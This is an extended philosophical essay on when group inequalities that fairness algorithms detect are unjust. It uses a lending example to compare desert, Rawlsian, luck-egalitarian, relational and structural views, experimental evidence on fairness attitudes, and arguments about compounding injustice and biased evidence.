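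John Rawls raised a deeper objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate upbringing, so it is hard to see how anyone deserves the rewards of effort. Nozick answered that the basis of desert need not itself be deserved "all the way down". A pianist, for example, can deserve applause even if she did nothing to deserve her hands. This seems right about applause, which is meant to honor the pianist, but it is less convincing about loans, because a lender mainly wants to be repaid.

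### Fair chances and bad luck

Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Khan and colleagues shorten this to "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". The part of the gap that comes from schooling is unjust under this principle, because equally able children end up with different earnings and so different chances of repaying. Rawls would allow some inheritance but tax it to prevent large concentrations of wealth. Strictly, the principle is about access to jobs and offices, so a loan matters mostly because it can pay for a degree or a business.

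Rawls's view is harder to apply to the lender. His principles apply to a society's main institutions taken together and don't tell a bank how to rank applicants. Khan and colleagues add that by the time an automated system scores an adult, it is too late to give that person a better childhood. Computer scientists have therefore reinterpreted the principle as a rule for the decision itself, such as demographic parity, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. Under demographic parity, the lender would approve equal shares of A and B.

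This could hurt some of the people it is supposed to help, because a borrower who still lacks savings may default and end up worse off than before. A Rawlsian would probably do better to improve schools, tax estates, and let the bank lend carefully in the meantime, though that would do little for an applicant who needs the money this year.

Critics object that Rawls's principle corrects for class but not for talent, although nobody earns their talents either. Rawls agreed, so he added the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Risk-based lending could conceivably satisfy the difference principle if accurate scores made credit cheaper for the poorest borrowers than it would otherwise be. Rawls also conceded that chances can never be fully equal while children grow up in different families. This is one reason Fishkin would rather open up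 more routes to each good than try to equalize everyone's chances.

Luck egalitarians want to correct for more than class. They build on Ronald Dworkin's 1981 distinction between the results of gambles people choose to take and "brute luck", such as having rich parents or being hit by lightning. They consider inequalities fair if they result from responsible choices but not if they result from brute luck. On this view, at least six of the ten points are unjust, and whether the other four are depends on what explains them.

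The economist John Roemer worked out how to apply this. He sorts people into types who share the same circumstances, such as parental wealth and schooling, and measures effort by a person's rank within their type. People at the same rank in different types should do equally well. A lender who followed Roemer might approve the 70 percent of each type with the best payment records. The types need not match groups A and B. A poor applicant from group A would get the same allowance as an equally poor applicant from group B, and a rich applicant from group B would get no allowance for wealth. So someone who objects to the gap because bad luck caused it has little reason to care about group membership once the lender knows each applicant's background, unless membership itself brings bad luck.

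*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) presents leveling down as the main difficulty for egalitarians. The lender could close its gap by refusing more people in group A, without benefiting anyone in group B. The paper takes an extreme case from Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of medicine to survive and there are only forty units. With equal shares of four, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. Luck egalitarians such as G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin answer that justice requires equality, but that other values can outweigh it. This answer saves them from absurd conclusions, but it also means that the lender can't use luck egalitarianism to decide what to do until it knows how much the other values weigh.

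### Standing and structure

Elizabeth Anderson criticized luck egalitarianism for different reasons in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999). She thought it harsh to people who choose badly, since it seems to allow a society to abandon an uninsured driver who causes a crash. She also thought it insulting to the people it helps, and imagined a government board that mails them compensation with letters explaining that they are untalented or ugly. Roemer's lender would have a similar problem if it had to ask applicants to show how much of their bad record was misfortune. Luck egalitarians reply that they can provide a safety net on other grounds, such as compassion, but Anderson's supporters would say that citizens should not have to depend on compassion.

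In Anderson's own view, known as relational equality, the point of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Everyone should have enough to take part in society as a citizen, and nobody should have to submit to another person's whims. MacKinnon's definition of inequality as a ranking of groups is also relational. On this view, a ten-point gap in repayment is unjust if it results from or helps sustain relations such as segregation or stigma, but not in itself.

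Khan and colleagues quote an example of what Anderson, in her later work on racial segregation, calls "discrimination laundering". American law forbids employers to discriminate when they offer training, but lets them prefer better-trained candidates, even when earlier discrimination explains who got the training. Similarly, a bank may legally mark down people in group B for having no mortgage history, even if they have none because a bank illegally refused mortgages to their group.

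A relational egalitarian would also ask what happens to the people the lender refuses. If they can go to another bank, the refusal does little to their standing. If every ordinary bank uses the same score, they may be left with a single lender that can set whatever terms it likes. Only the second case looks like subordination, even though the score and the gap are the same in both.

The main worry about Anderson's view is that it is vague and may allow too much inequality. A society could guarantee everyone a decent minimum and courteous treatment while a few families owned most of the wealth. Anderson answers that the acceptable amount of inequality depends on how easily money turns into status and political influence. This would rule out a great deal of inequality in a country where the rich can buy elections. The answer is sensible, but it makes the verdict depend on facts about power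 that are much harder to measure than repayment rates. Proving that a particular gap reflects hierarchy is also difficult.

Iris Marion Young moved the focus from relations to the processes that produce them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) quotes her definition, under which structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while giving others wide opportunities. It comes from many people and institutions pursuing their own aims, mostly within accepted rules. On Young's view, the result can be unjust even if the parents who helped with $3,000, the families who moved near good schools and the bank that wanted its money back all acted reasonably.

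Kasirzadeh applies this to lending with the story of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's growth has pushed up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate, and she can't afford anywhere else. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans, using an algorithm that satisfies a standard fairness metric. Mandy gets the maximum amount, but Kasirzadeh expects her to sink into debt anyway because rents are still too high. That outcome isn't certain, since the loan might keep Mandy housed until she found better work. But the story shows that someone can receive the maximum loan under a fair allocation rule and still have the problem that made her apply.

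Young thought that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, in proportion to their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organize with others. She did not think such cases call mainly for blame. A bank's executives would bear more responsibility than its clerks. Borrowers have an interest in reform but little power, so their part might be to organize and put pressure on the bank.

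In a foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objected that people could go on neglecting this duty forever if nobody may blame them for past neglect. Kasirzadeh's reading allows blame for those who fail to take their responsibilities seriously, which meets part of the objection. But the lender still couldn't use it to decide how much reform would be enough, or whether to change its cut-off now.

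Young thought that comparing groups was necessary because individual cases hide the processes behind them. Hertweck and colleagues note that most theories of distributive justice are about individuals, while fairness metrics compare groups. Since any real system will fall short of its ideal, they suggest that an auditor can connect the two by checking whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. If the ideal is a loan for everyone who would repay it, for example, the auditor would look at who is wrongly refused. This works for a range of ideals, but Nozick would reject it because he thought no pattern of results was the ideal.

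### Closing the gap without reducing inequality

The political scientist Adolph Reed and the literary scholar Walter Benn Michaels, both on the left, think focusing on gaps between groups is a mistake. Their essay "The Trouble with Disparity" (2020) argues that a society can eliminate racial disparities and remain just as unequal. Reed had earlier pointed out that, judged by disparities alone, a society in which 1 percent of the people controlled 90 percent of the resources could be just, as long as the 1 percent included the right proportions of Black people, Hispanic people and women.

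Suppose groups A and B have five people each. Two people in group A earn $500,000 a year, and the other eight people earn $20,000. The average income is $212,000 in group A and $20,000 in group B. If one of the rich people in group A swaps incomes with someone in group B, both averages become $116,000 and the gap between the groups disappears. But there are still two incomes of $500,000 and eight of $20,000, so overall inequality is unchanged by any measure.

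Lending works the same way if the number of loans is fixed. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the lender approves 60 from A and 40 from B. If it switches to 50 from each, it still refuses 100 people. The ten extra approvals in group B probably go to its better-off members, who were closest to the cut-off. Reed and Michaels make a related point about American wealth, citing a calculation by the policy analyst Matt Bruenig. Eliminating the wealth gap between the bottom 90 percent of Black Americans and the bottom 90 percent of white Americans would leave more than three quarters of the gap in average wealth, because the richest tenth own most of the wealth.

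Reed and Michaels accept that racism exists and support laws against discrimination, but they claim the injustice in the repayment gap is mostly that some people have too little money to get through a bad month. Since group B contains more of those people, higher wages and public benefits for everyone would help it most. They would probably think the lender's score matters much less than the wages of the people the lender refuses.

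Critics reply that this underrates what a racial ranking does to people who aren't poor. A Black doctor whom a bank treats with suspicion has a complaint that no wage policy addresses. Programs nominally open to everyone have also left groups out, as American social insurance did in the 1930s when it excluded farm and domestic workers, many of them Black. And closing a gap between groups can also reduce total inequality, as when group B catches up because its poorest members get better schools. The example of people trading places shows that equal averages are not enough for a just economy, which few of the philosophers discussed here would deny. It is a stronger criticism of companies and agencies that report a closed gap as if justice required nothing more.

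### Assumptions about data

Computer scientists often take sides in these disputes without saying so. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, tried to make the hidden assumptions explicit. They describe a decision as a path through three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities the decision maker would ideally judge, such as an applicant's financial reliability. The observed space contains measurable information, such as payment records, and the decision space contains the results. In each space, the distance between two people represents how alike they are for the purpose at hand. They define a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar results.

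Nobody can observe the construct space, so the designer has to assume something about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that differences between people's records match their real differences, give or take a small error. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, so any large difference between their records must come from the measurement.

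Friedler and colleagues prove that the two assumptions call for different procedures. If records describe people accurately ("what you see is what you get"), a lender can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly, and forcing equal results on the groups would be unfair. If all groups are equal but the records are biased, treating similar records similarly passes the bias on, and the lender avoids discrimination by giving the groups similar results. Friedler and colleagues also prove that a strict yes-or-no decision can never be completely fair in their sense, whatever the records are like. For example, a lender with an 85 percent cut-off refuses an applicant at 84.9 and approves a nearly identical one at 85.1.

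A little algebra shows why data alone can't settle which assumption is right. Let O be a group's average score on the records, C its average on the real quality, and M the average error that measurement adds. Then:

O(A) − O(B) = [C(A) − C(B)] + [M(A) − M(B)]

Suppose the records differ by 60 points. "What you see is what you get" attributes all 60 to a real difference, while "we're all equal" attributes all 60 to error in the records. A real difference of 35 points and an error of 25 would fit the records just as well. Data on a million more loans would let the lender estimate the 60-point gap more precisely, but would not show how much of it is error. A second measure, such as a reference from an employer, adds another equation but also another unknown error.

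The same goes for arrest records as a measure of reoffending. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), Yeom and Tschantz note that researchers typically can't measure true reoffending, so they have to make an assumption about whether the groups really differ.

Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African American students. Such a finding makes the "what you see is what you get" assumption less plausible for that test. But researchers can find bias in one measure only by assuming that some other measure is accurate.

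Loans seem to be an easier case because a bank can see who repays, but repayment data can't settle which quality ought to matter. If it is whether a person will repay, then the rates of 90 percent and 80 percent reflect a real difference between the groups. A critic can answer that it ought to be how reliably people pay when they have the money. By that standard, the $3,000 from a borrower's parents introduces an error into the measurement, whereas the bank counts it as part of what makes the borrower likely to repay.

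Friedler and colleagues offer a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ but the decision maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but on the second the assumption is a moral view that no data could refute. Following Roemer, they suggest that people disagree about when the playing field should be level. Someone who would level it at birth and then hold people responsible for their own choices may accept an adult's credit record at face value, while someone who thinks it should be level on the day of the application will not.

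Both assumptions are extremes, and the truth in most settings probably lies between them. They are still useful as labels. In *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich use them to classify methods for ranking people, according to whether a method aims at equal treatment or equal outcomes. The labels fit the argument between merit and luck quite well, but they fit other positions less well. Nozick's lender doesn't need accurate measurements to be within its rights. Young would object even if the measurements were perfect, because her objection is to what the processes do to people.

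### Why the disagreement persists

In a 1956 paper, the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them properly will keep arguing about how to use them. People use such a concept to approve or disapprove of something with several parts, and they can reasonably rank the parts differently. Gallie imagined a sport with no fixed scoring, in which each team excels at a different aspect of the game and each set of fans insists that its team are the true champions. His examples of essentially contested concepts included art, democracy and social justice.

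"Unjust inequality" fits much of this description. To call an inequality unjust is to condemn it, and that judgment can depend on how people came to have what they have, what they did, what chances they had, and how others treat them. Each of the philosophers above gives priority to a different consideration. Gallie also thought that rival users of a contested concept must share an original example, or they would be talking about different things. For injustice, slavery may be that example. Nozick could condemn it as the theft of people's labor and liberty, Rawls as the denial of equal basic rights, and Anderson as domination. They agree that slavery is unjust but draw on different features of it when they judge something like a repayment gap.

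Rawls gave another explanation in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He listed several "burdens of judgement", reasons why careful and sincere people disagree, and all of them apply to the lender. The evidence is complex, so economists might dispute whether family advantages explain six points or three. People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Concepts have borderline cases, and it is unclear whether thrift learned from one's parents is a circumstance or a choice. Experience affects judgement, so someone who has been refused credit may see the case differently from a loan officer who watched a small bank fail. There are different kinds of moral considerations on both sides, and no society can make room for every value.

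Rawls used the burdens of judgment mainly to explain disagreement about religion and the good life. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that they explain disagreement about justice just as well, which seems right, given how much Rawls and Nozick disagreed. Some answers can still be better than others. Gallie thought that argument could improve people's understanding of a contested concept, and a view about the lender can rest on mistakes in history or arithmetic.

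Some of the disagreement also reflects people's circumstances rather than their arguments. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people tend to hold beliefs about the sources of inequality that suit their own position. Among Norwegian 15-year-olds, those from families in the bottom fifth for both income and education were more likely than others to divide earnings equally between two workers who had produced different amounts. Upbringing may matter from an early age. In an American trial that randomly assigned children aged three and four to full-time preschool, a parenting program or neither, the preschool children were more egalitarian than the control group more than two years after the intervention ended. A lender who finds desert convincing, or an applicant who finds luck egalitarianism convincing, therefore has some reason to ask whether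 their position or upbringing has influenced that view.

### What people choose with real money

When people disagree in surveys about whether an inequality is unfair, they may hold different principles or just different beliefs about its cause. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, separated the two by telling people the cause. They hired 1,334 workers online for small tasks and matched the completed tasks in pairs. In each pair, one worker initially got $6 and the other got nothing. Then 2,000 members of the public, half in the United States and half in Norway, each decided whether to move money between the workers in one pair. The workers received whatever these spectators chose.

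The researchers randomly assigned the spectators to three conditions. In the first, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the second, the money had gone to the more productive worker. In the third, a lottery had again decided, but giving the loser one dollar cost the winner two.

When luck had decided which worker won the money, 53.5 percent of Americans and 78.4 percent of Norwegians split it equally. Making redistribution wasteful hardly mattered, as 58.1 percent of Americans still chose an equal split. When productivity had decided the winner, only 15.3 percent of Americans and 35.6 percent of Norwegians split the money equally. Almås and colleagues used these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. Egalitarians divide the money equally even when one worker produced more, libertarians leave it all with the winner even when luck decided, and meritocrats accept inequality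 from productivity but not from luck.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of these | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers estimated these figures for whole populations by comparing the conditions. The two countries have similar shares of meritocrats and differ mostly in the shares of the other two groups. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (everything to one worker), the average choice was 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. Nationality also mattered more than politics. Norwegian conservatives chose more equal pay, averaging 0.32, than Americans who were not conservative, who averaged 0.40.

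The researchers and their colleague Erik Sørensen later ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, reported in *Fairness Across the World*. They collected the data in 2018, and the study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, people chose an average inequality of 0.366 when the outcome depended on luck and 0.678 when it depended on merit. Choices differed between countries mostly when the outcome depended on luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reported that people in Norway chose the least inequality and people in China the most, and that the libertarian view was most common in China and India. Most people in those two countries opposed redistributing money gained by chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on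 the study.

This is awkward for anyone who assumes people agree that inequalities due to luck are unfair. Much of the argument about the lender, including Rawls's objection to class privilege and Roemer's types, starts from the idea that people shouldn't lose out because of things they didn't choose. That idea has wide support in rich Western countries but much less in some of the most populous countries. The majority could be wrong about luck in either China or Norway. Tungodden also told Science Norway that the word "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, since people in some cultures believe that everything happens for a reason and nothing is due to luck.

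Many people don't hold any of the three views in a pure form. Preuss, Reyes, Somerville and colleagues (2026), in *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?*, ran a related experiment with MBA students. About 23 percent were libertarians, 23 percent meritocrats and 10 percent egalitarians, while 44 percent fitted none of these categories. Many in that last group redistributed more when luck decided the outcome than when performance did, but still let the lucky worker keep an advantage.

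The labels also match the philosophical positions only loosely. Almås and colleagues accept that their "libertarians" are people who find the existing distribution fair, whereas for Nozick its fairness depends on how it came about. The spectators knew nothing about the workers' social groups and would never deal with the workers again, so the experiment could not capture the concerns of Anderson or Young.

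Most importantly for the lender, the experiments compared inequality caused by a pure lottery with inequality caused by a difference in productivity, and the repayment gap fits neither case. Almás and colleagues write that researchers still need to find out how people judge accidents of birth, such as race, gender and parental wealth. Their spectators did not learn whether the more productive worker had tried harder or had more ability. A spectator who let that worker keep all $6 might have decided differently after learning that her parents had paid for lessons.

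## When past injustice makes a present prediction objectionable

Suppose people agree on why Black borrowers fall behind on loans more often than white borrowers. Employers turned away Black applicants for decades, which lowered Black families' incomes, and people with low incomes fall behind more often. A lender that took no part in the discrimination uses income to predict repayment, and its predictions are accurate. It isn't obvious that the lender does anything wrong. The employers owe something to the people they turned away, and perhaps the state that allowed it does too, but the lender has only used a fact about income and repayment.

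*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, a 2026 article, argues that a computed procedure does not discriminate if its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group, a view that suits the lender. It treats the justice of the resulting distribution as a separate matter with its own requirements. This distinction is useful, but the lender still has to make a single decision about the applicant and needs to know whether past injustice should affect it.

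### Hellman's duty

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that it does count. People may have duties to build juster institutions and to compensate victims, but Hellman sets those aside and considers how to treat a victim of injustice whom one happens to be dealing with now. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone has suffered an injustice.
2. An actor who did not commit it takes the injustice, or one of its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision about the victim.
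3. The decision deepens or prolongs the harm that the injustice caused.
4. An actor who does both of these things bears some responsibility for the extra harm.
5. So the actor has a moral reason not to make the decision, although other reasons may outweigh it.

Hellman calls this compounding injustice because two meanings of "compound" fit. A compound is a mixture, here of the actor's conduct and the original wrongdoer's, and to compound a problem is to make it worse.

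Hellman's clearest example is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, and those who leave are at especially high risk of being killed. A life insurer that prices by risk will therefore use the abuse as a reason to charge Amy more, so the abuse also costs her money.

Few decisions use an injustice so directly. Hellman's next example is Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills may know nothing about her school. Hellman still counts the rejection as compounding the injustice, because the employer chooses the hiring criteria and their weights, and Aliyah's poor skills are an immediate effect of the injustice. Premise 2 has to cover cases like this if the duty is to matter much for algorithms, since a lender's data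 will seldom record discrimination itself but will include many of its effects.

An action can make a victim of injustice worse off without compounding the injustice. In an earlier paper, Hellman imagined a business opening near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business adds to the harm of the robbery, but it compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting trouble is a reason for opening there.

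The duty in premise 5 can be outweighed. Hellman considers someone whose partner has become abusive after suffering abuse. The partner's history is a reason to allow time for treatment, but not a strong enough reason to stay in danger. Hellman thinks the duty should prevail in Amy's case. For jobs and loans, she allows that the duty may help only applicants who fall just short of the standard. The duty is also weaker when it is less likely that injustice caused the trait.

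Comparing groups could easily miss what is wrong in Amy's case. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that nearly all fairness metrics are comparative, but some injustices consist of violating a person's rights, regardless of how anyone else fares. For example, an insurer could charge men and women the same average premium and still charge Amy extra because she had been beaten.

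Hellman also distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that the data accurately record. If sexist managers underrate women, a hiring model trained on their reviews will score women too low, and better data would help. Darnell, the applicant in Hellman's lending example, really does earn less because employers have discriminated against him, so better data would not solve the problem. A lender might try replacing income with credit history, health and marital status. But these traits may reflect the same injustice, because low pay can damage a credit record, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

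### The health-care algorithm

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. The best-known study of past inequality in an algorithm's data, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined one widely used product.

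Researchers had data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. An algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high need. Among patients with the same score, the researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

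Patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically became candidates for the program, and 17.7 percent of them were Black. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent. Black patients were about 12 percent of the sample, so an auditor who checked the original selection for demographic parity would have found them overrepresented at 17.7 percent and might have concluded that the algorithm favored them.

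Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The new target reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth, or 84 percent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

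Later work suggests that a hospital could have found the problem with few resources. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) used a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, to work out which prediction target would minimize the bias. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer and the health system should have checked before deployment what predicted cost measured, and for whom. It adds that selecting the right patients may not be enough, because enrollment also depends on whether staff can reach patients and share a language with them, and whether patients trust the staff.

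The original study examined one algorithm at one medical center, and the researchers warned that the results might not apply elsewhere (*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 2026). Predicting cost is still common. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to predict one-year costs as a more accurate alternative to the score that the US government uses to adjust payments for more than 65 million people. Cost is a more sensible target there because the payments are meant to cover costs, but underspending on some patients could still lower the payments for people like them.

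This is a relatively easy case for Hellman's duty. The algorithm predicted cost accurately but not illness, which was what the hospital cared about. Correcting the target made the selection both fairer and more accurate, so even someone who thinks history is irrelevant should have wanted the change. Darnell's lender can't make a similar correction, because it wants to know who will repay and his low income is relevant to that.

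### When nobody can trace the wrong

Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that the lender should worry about the future instead of the past. Inequality is patterned, in his sense, when members of a socially important group, such as a race, make up a disproportionate share of the worse off. He argues that patterned inequality causes harm that the same degree of inequality without the pattern would not.

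If employers notice that race correlates with training and use race as a shortcut, Black workers have less reason to get training, because employers may not believe they have it. The correlation then grows. People's friends, neighbors and useful contacts also tend to be of their own race, so one person's lost job makes it harder for others in the group to find work. Stigma makes the public more likely to see the results as normal or as the group's own fault. Eidelson illustrates this by contrasting the American response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

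Eidelson accepts that centuries of oppression produced racial inequality in the United States, but thinks the case for reducing it would be just as strong if the same inequality had arisen without wrongdoing. To answer him, a lender would have to dispute that the inequality does the damage he describes, or that its own loans affect it. It would not be enough to say that nobody has traced Darnell's income to a particular wrong.

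Accuracy doesn't answer the objection either. Like Green's perfect predictor, an employer who knew exactly which candidates would perform best would leave the gap between groups in place. Eidelson adds that real predictions widen that gap. A future top performer from a disadvantaged background tends to have less in common with other top performers and more in common with people who do badly, so a model that picks the candidates most likely to succeed will often miss her.

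Because the argument is about consequences, it can also support a lender's stricter criteria. In Eidelson's mortgage example, a bank relaxes its criteria to make more loans to Black applicants, and many of the new borrowers lose their homes. If this sets back racial equality overall, Eidelson would keep the stricter criteria, even though they produce a larger gap in approvals.

The argument also does not help someone just as poor as Darnell who belongs to no disadvantaged group, because lending to them would not change the pattern. This consequence is harder to accept, though Eidelson openly acknowledges it. Reed and Michaels, who think the emphasis on gaps between groups distracts from poverty, would presumably see it as a reason to reject the approach.

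### Does the injustice itself matter?

Eidelson also doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. Suppose a state tests prisoners' personalities to measure how prone they are to violence. One prisoner, whose personality has been affected by child abuse, scores badly, and the state denies him early release. The state considers only his personality, which would be just as relevant in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the abuse gives this man no additional claim on the state, which owes him what it owes anyone equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their situation.

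Eidelson offers two other explanations for our reaction to Amy's case. First, the insurer is adding to the burdens of somebody who is already badly off through no fault of her own, which would be equally true if she had a hereditary heart condition. Second, an insurer who profits from knowing about abuse may seem to accept it. To show that this second concern doesn't require compounding, Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer turns her down because of a generalization about Black candidates that holds only because of injustice to others. The decision doesn't prolong any wrong against her, but it makes us uneasy in much the same way.

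Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion. According to the abstract in Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, the intuitions behind Hellman's duty fit better with a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps combined with a duty not to implicate oneself in injustice. On that view, the new harm would not need any connection to the old one. Aarhus University's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* summarizes another article by Lippert-Rasmussen, which adds that one can compound an injustice without disrespecting anybody.

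Hellman replied to Eidelson that their intuitions may differ. Readers can probably test their own best by comparing Amy with the woman who has a heart condition. Many people will feel that Amy's premium is worse, because it lets her abuser go on costing her money. But anyone who thinks both women should pay the ordinary price is relying on something broader than a duty about injustice.

Hellman illustrates this difficulty with Brett, who grew up in a family where crime was common and later comes up for parole. Family criminality predicts reoffending, but growing up in such a family may be a misfortune that nobody inflicted on him. Hellman suspects there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune, but she defends only the narrower principle against compounding injustice because she is more confident of it.

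### The same gap in a worse society

Lazar and Stone proposed in 2023 that background injustice should affect how much a gap in an algorithm's performance matters. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) says that, under their principle, an algorithm is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged groups.

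Suppose two countries use the same model, which predicts correctly for 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. In one country, group B is slightly poorer, while in the other, the government kept group B out of good schools until recently. A redesign would raise accuracy for B to 84 percent but lower it for A to 87 percent. On Lazar and Stone's view, the original accuracy gap is more troubling in the second country, so there is more reason to accept the redesign there. They would also see a stronger obligation to reduce the gap if it came from disinvestment in B's neighborhoods than from harmless differences in lifestyle.

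Lazar and Stone's principle avoids a fault in some tests of equal error rates, because it doesn't count making the model worse for everybody as an improvement. But the principle is about performance, so it gives no grounds for objecting to the perfect predictor in Green's argument, which performs equally well for everyone, however unjust the base rates. It also can't explain why two tools in the same city might differ morally, as Loi and colleagues point out, because both operate against the same background.

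### A test for the evidence

Loi and colleagues compare two policing tools. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When a violent crime is reported, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. Suppose both tools send police to the same minority neighborhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops, false identifications and shootings. Loi and colleagues think the historical system still seems less fair, and they try to explain why.

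Unequal error rates don't explain the difference between the two systems. It would remain even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on historical data, so that both systems had the same false positive rates. Hellman's duty doesn't explain it either, since both systems add the harms of policing to the harms of segregation. The objection that prediction treats people as if they had no choice also seems inadequate. Police reasonably prepare for trouble at protests and busy stations, and many people would be less bothered by a reoffending score that used stress hormones than by one that used ZIP codes, though neither leaves much room for choice.

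They answer that the two systems depend on injustice in different ways. A camera would show who committed a crime even in a just society. Historical data about a poor, segregated neighborhood would be much less informative there, because without segregation and disinvestment crime would probably be spread more evenly. Their test begins by identifying the mechanism that makes the evidence informative and deciding whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice. If it is, one imagines a nearby world without it and considers whether the evidence would still be informative. If it would not, the evidence fails the test, and people should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict anyone.

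| Evidence | Why it is informative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated neighborhood | Segregation and disinvestment concentrate poverty and crime | Fails |
| Past crime near a busy station | Crowds give thieves opportunities | Passes |
| Several break-ins on one block in a few nights | Burglars return to the same area | Passes |
| Camera footage of a crime | The camera records what happened | Passes |
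| A defendant's past arrests | Continuing hardship and unequal policing | Probably fails |
| Threats made during the current offense | They show what the defendant may intend | Passes |

The test gives more surprising results in medicine. Suppose doctors must decide who gets a scarce drug. A gene that stops the drug from working passes the test as evidence. So does type 2 diabetes, if it makes the drug less effective, even when the patient has diabetes partly because of unjust living conditions. The drug would work just as badly in a diabetic patient in a just world. Unstable housing fails the test because it predicts poor results only by making it hard for patients to store medicine and get to appointments.

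Loi and colleagues accept that refusing treatment compounds injustice in both the diabetes case and the housing case, though they convincingly identify a practical difference. In the housing case, a hospital can make the drug work by providing transport or help with housing, but no such help will make it work for the patient with diabetes.

Evidence that fails the test can also be a good reason to help. If unjust conditions put a community at higher risk of diabetes, Loi and colleagues think the injustice strengthens the case for using that information to offer preventive care. A city could likewise use historical crime data to decide where to install street lights or pay for mediation between neighbors. They acknowledge that extra police might reduce crime more effectively, but argue that police can also be supportive if they act as fellow neighbors and not as an outside force. Their conclusion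 therefore depends on how residents experience the patrols, which a city may not know when it decides where to send them.

Many decisions fall between punishment and support. The extra help in the health-care program was limited, so choosing one patient meant passing over another. The program also shows that passing the test is not enough. Past spending passes because it would be better evidence of illness than it is now if everyone had equal access to care. But access was unequal, so spending misled the hospital. Loi and colleagues also require evidence to be informative in the actual world, and spending did badly on that ordinary requirement.

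### Which just world?

Loi and colleagues consider two objections to their test. The first is that injustice affects everything, so nobody can imagine removing segregation while leaving the rest of society in place. They reply that this is too broad, because the optics of a camera and the chemistry of a drug plainly don't depend on segregation. The second objection is that nobody knows what a just world would be like. They reply that the test requires only reasonable confidence about it. In a just world, eyewitnesses would still see suspects running away, but ZIP codes would probably stop predicting who repays a loan.

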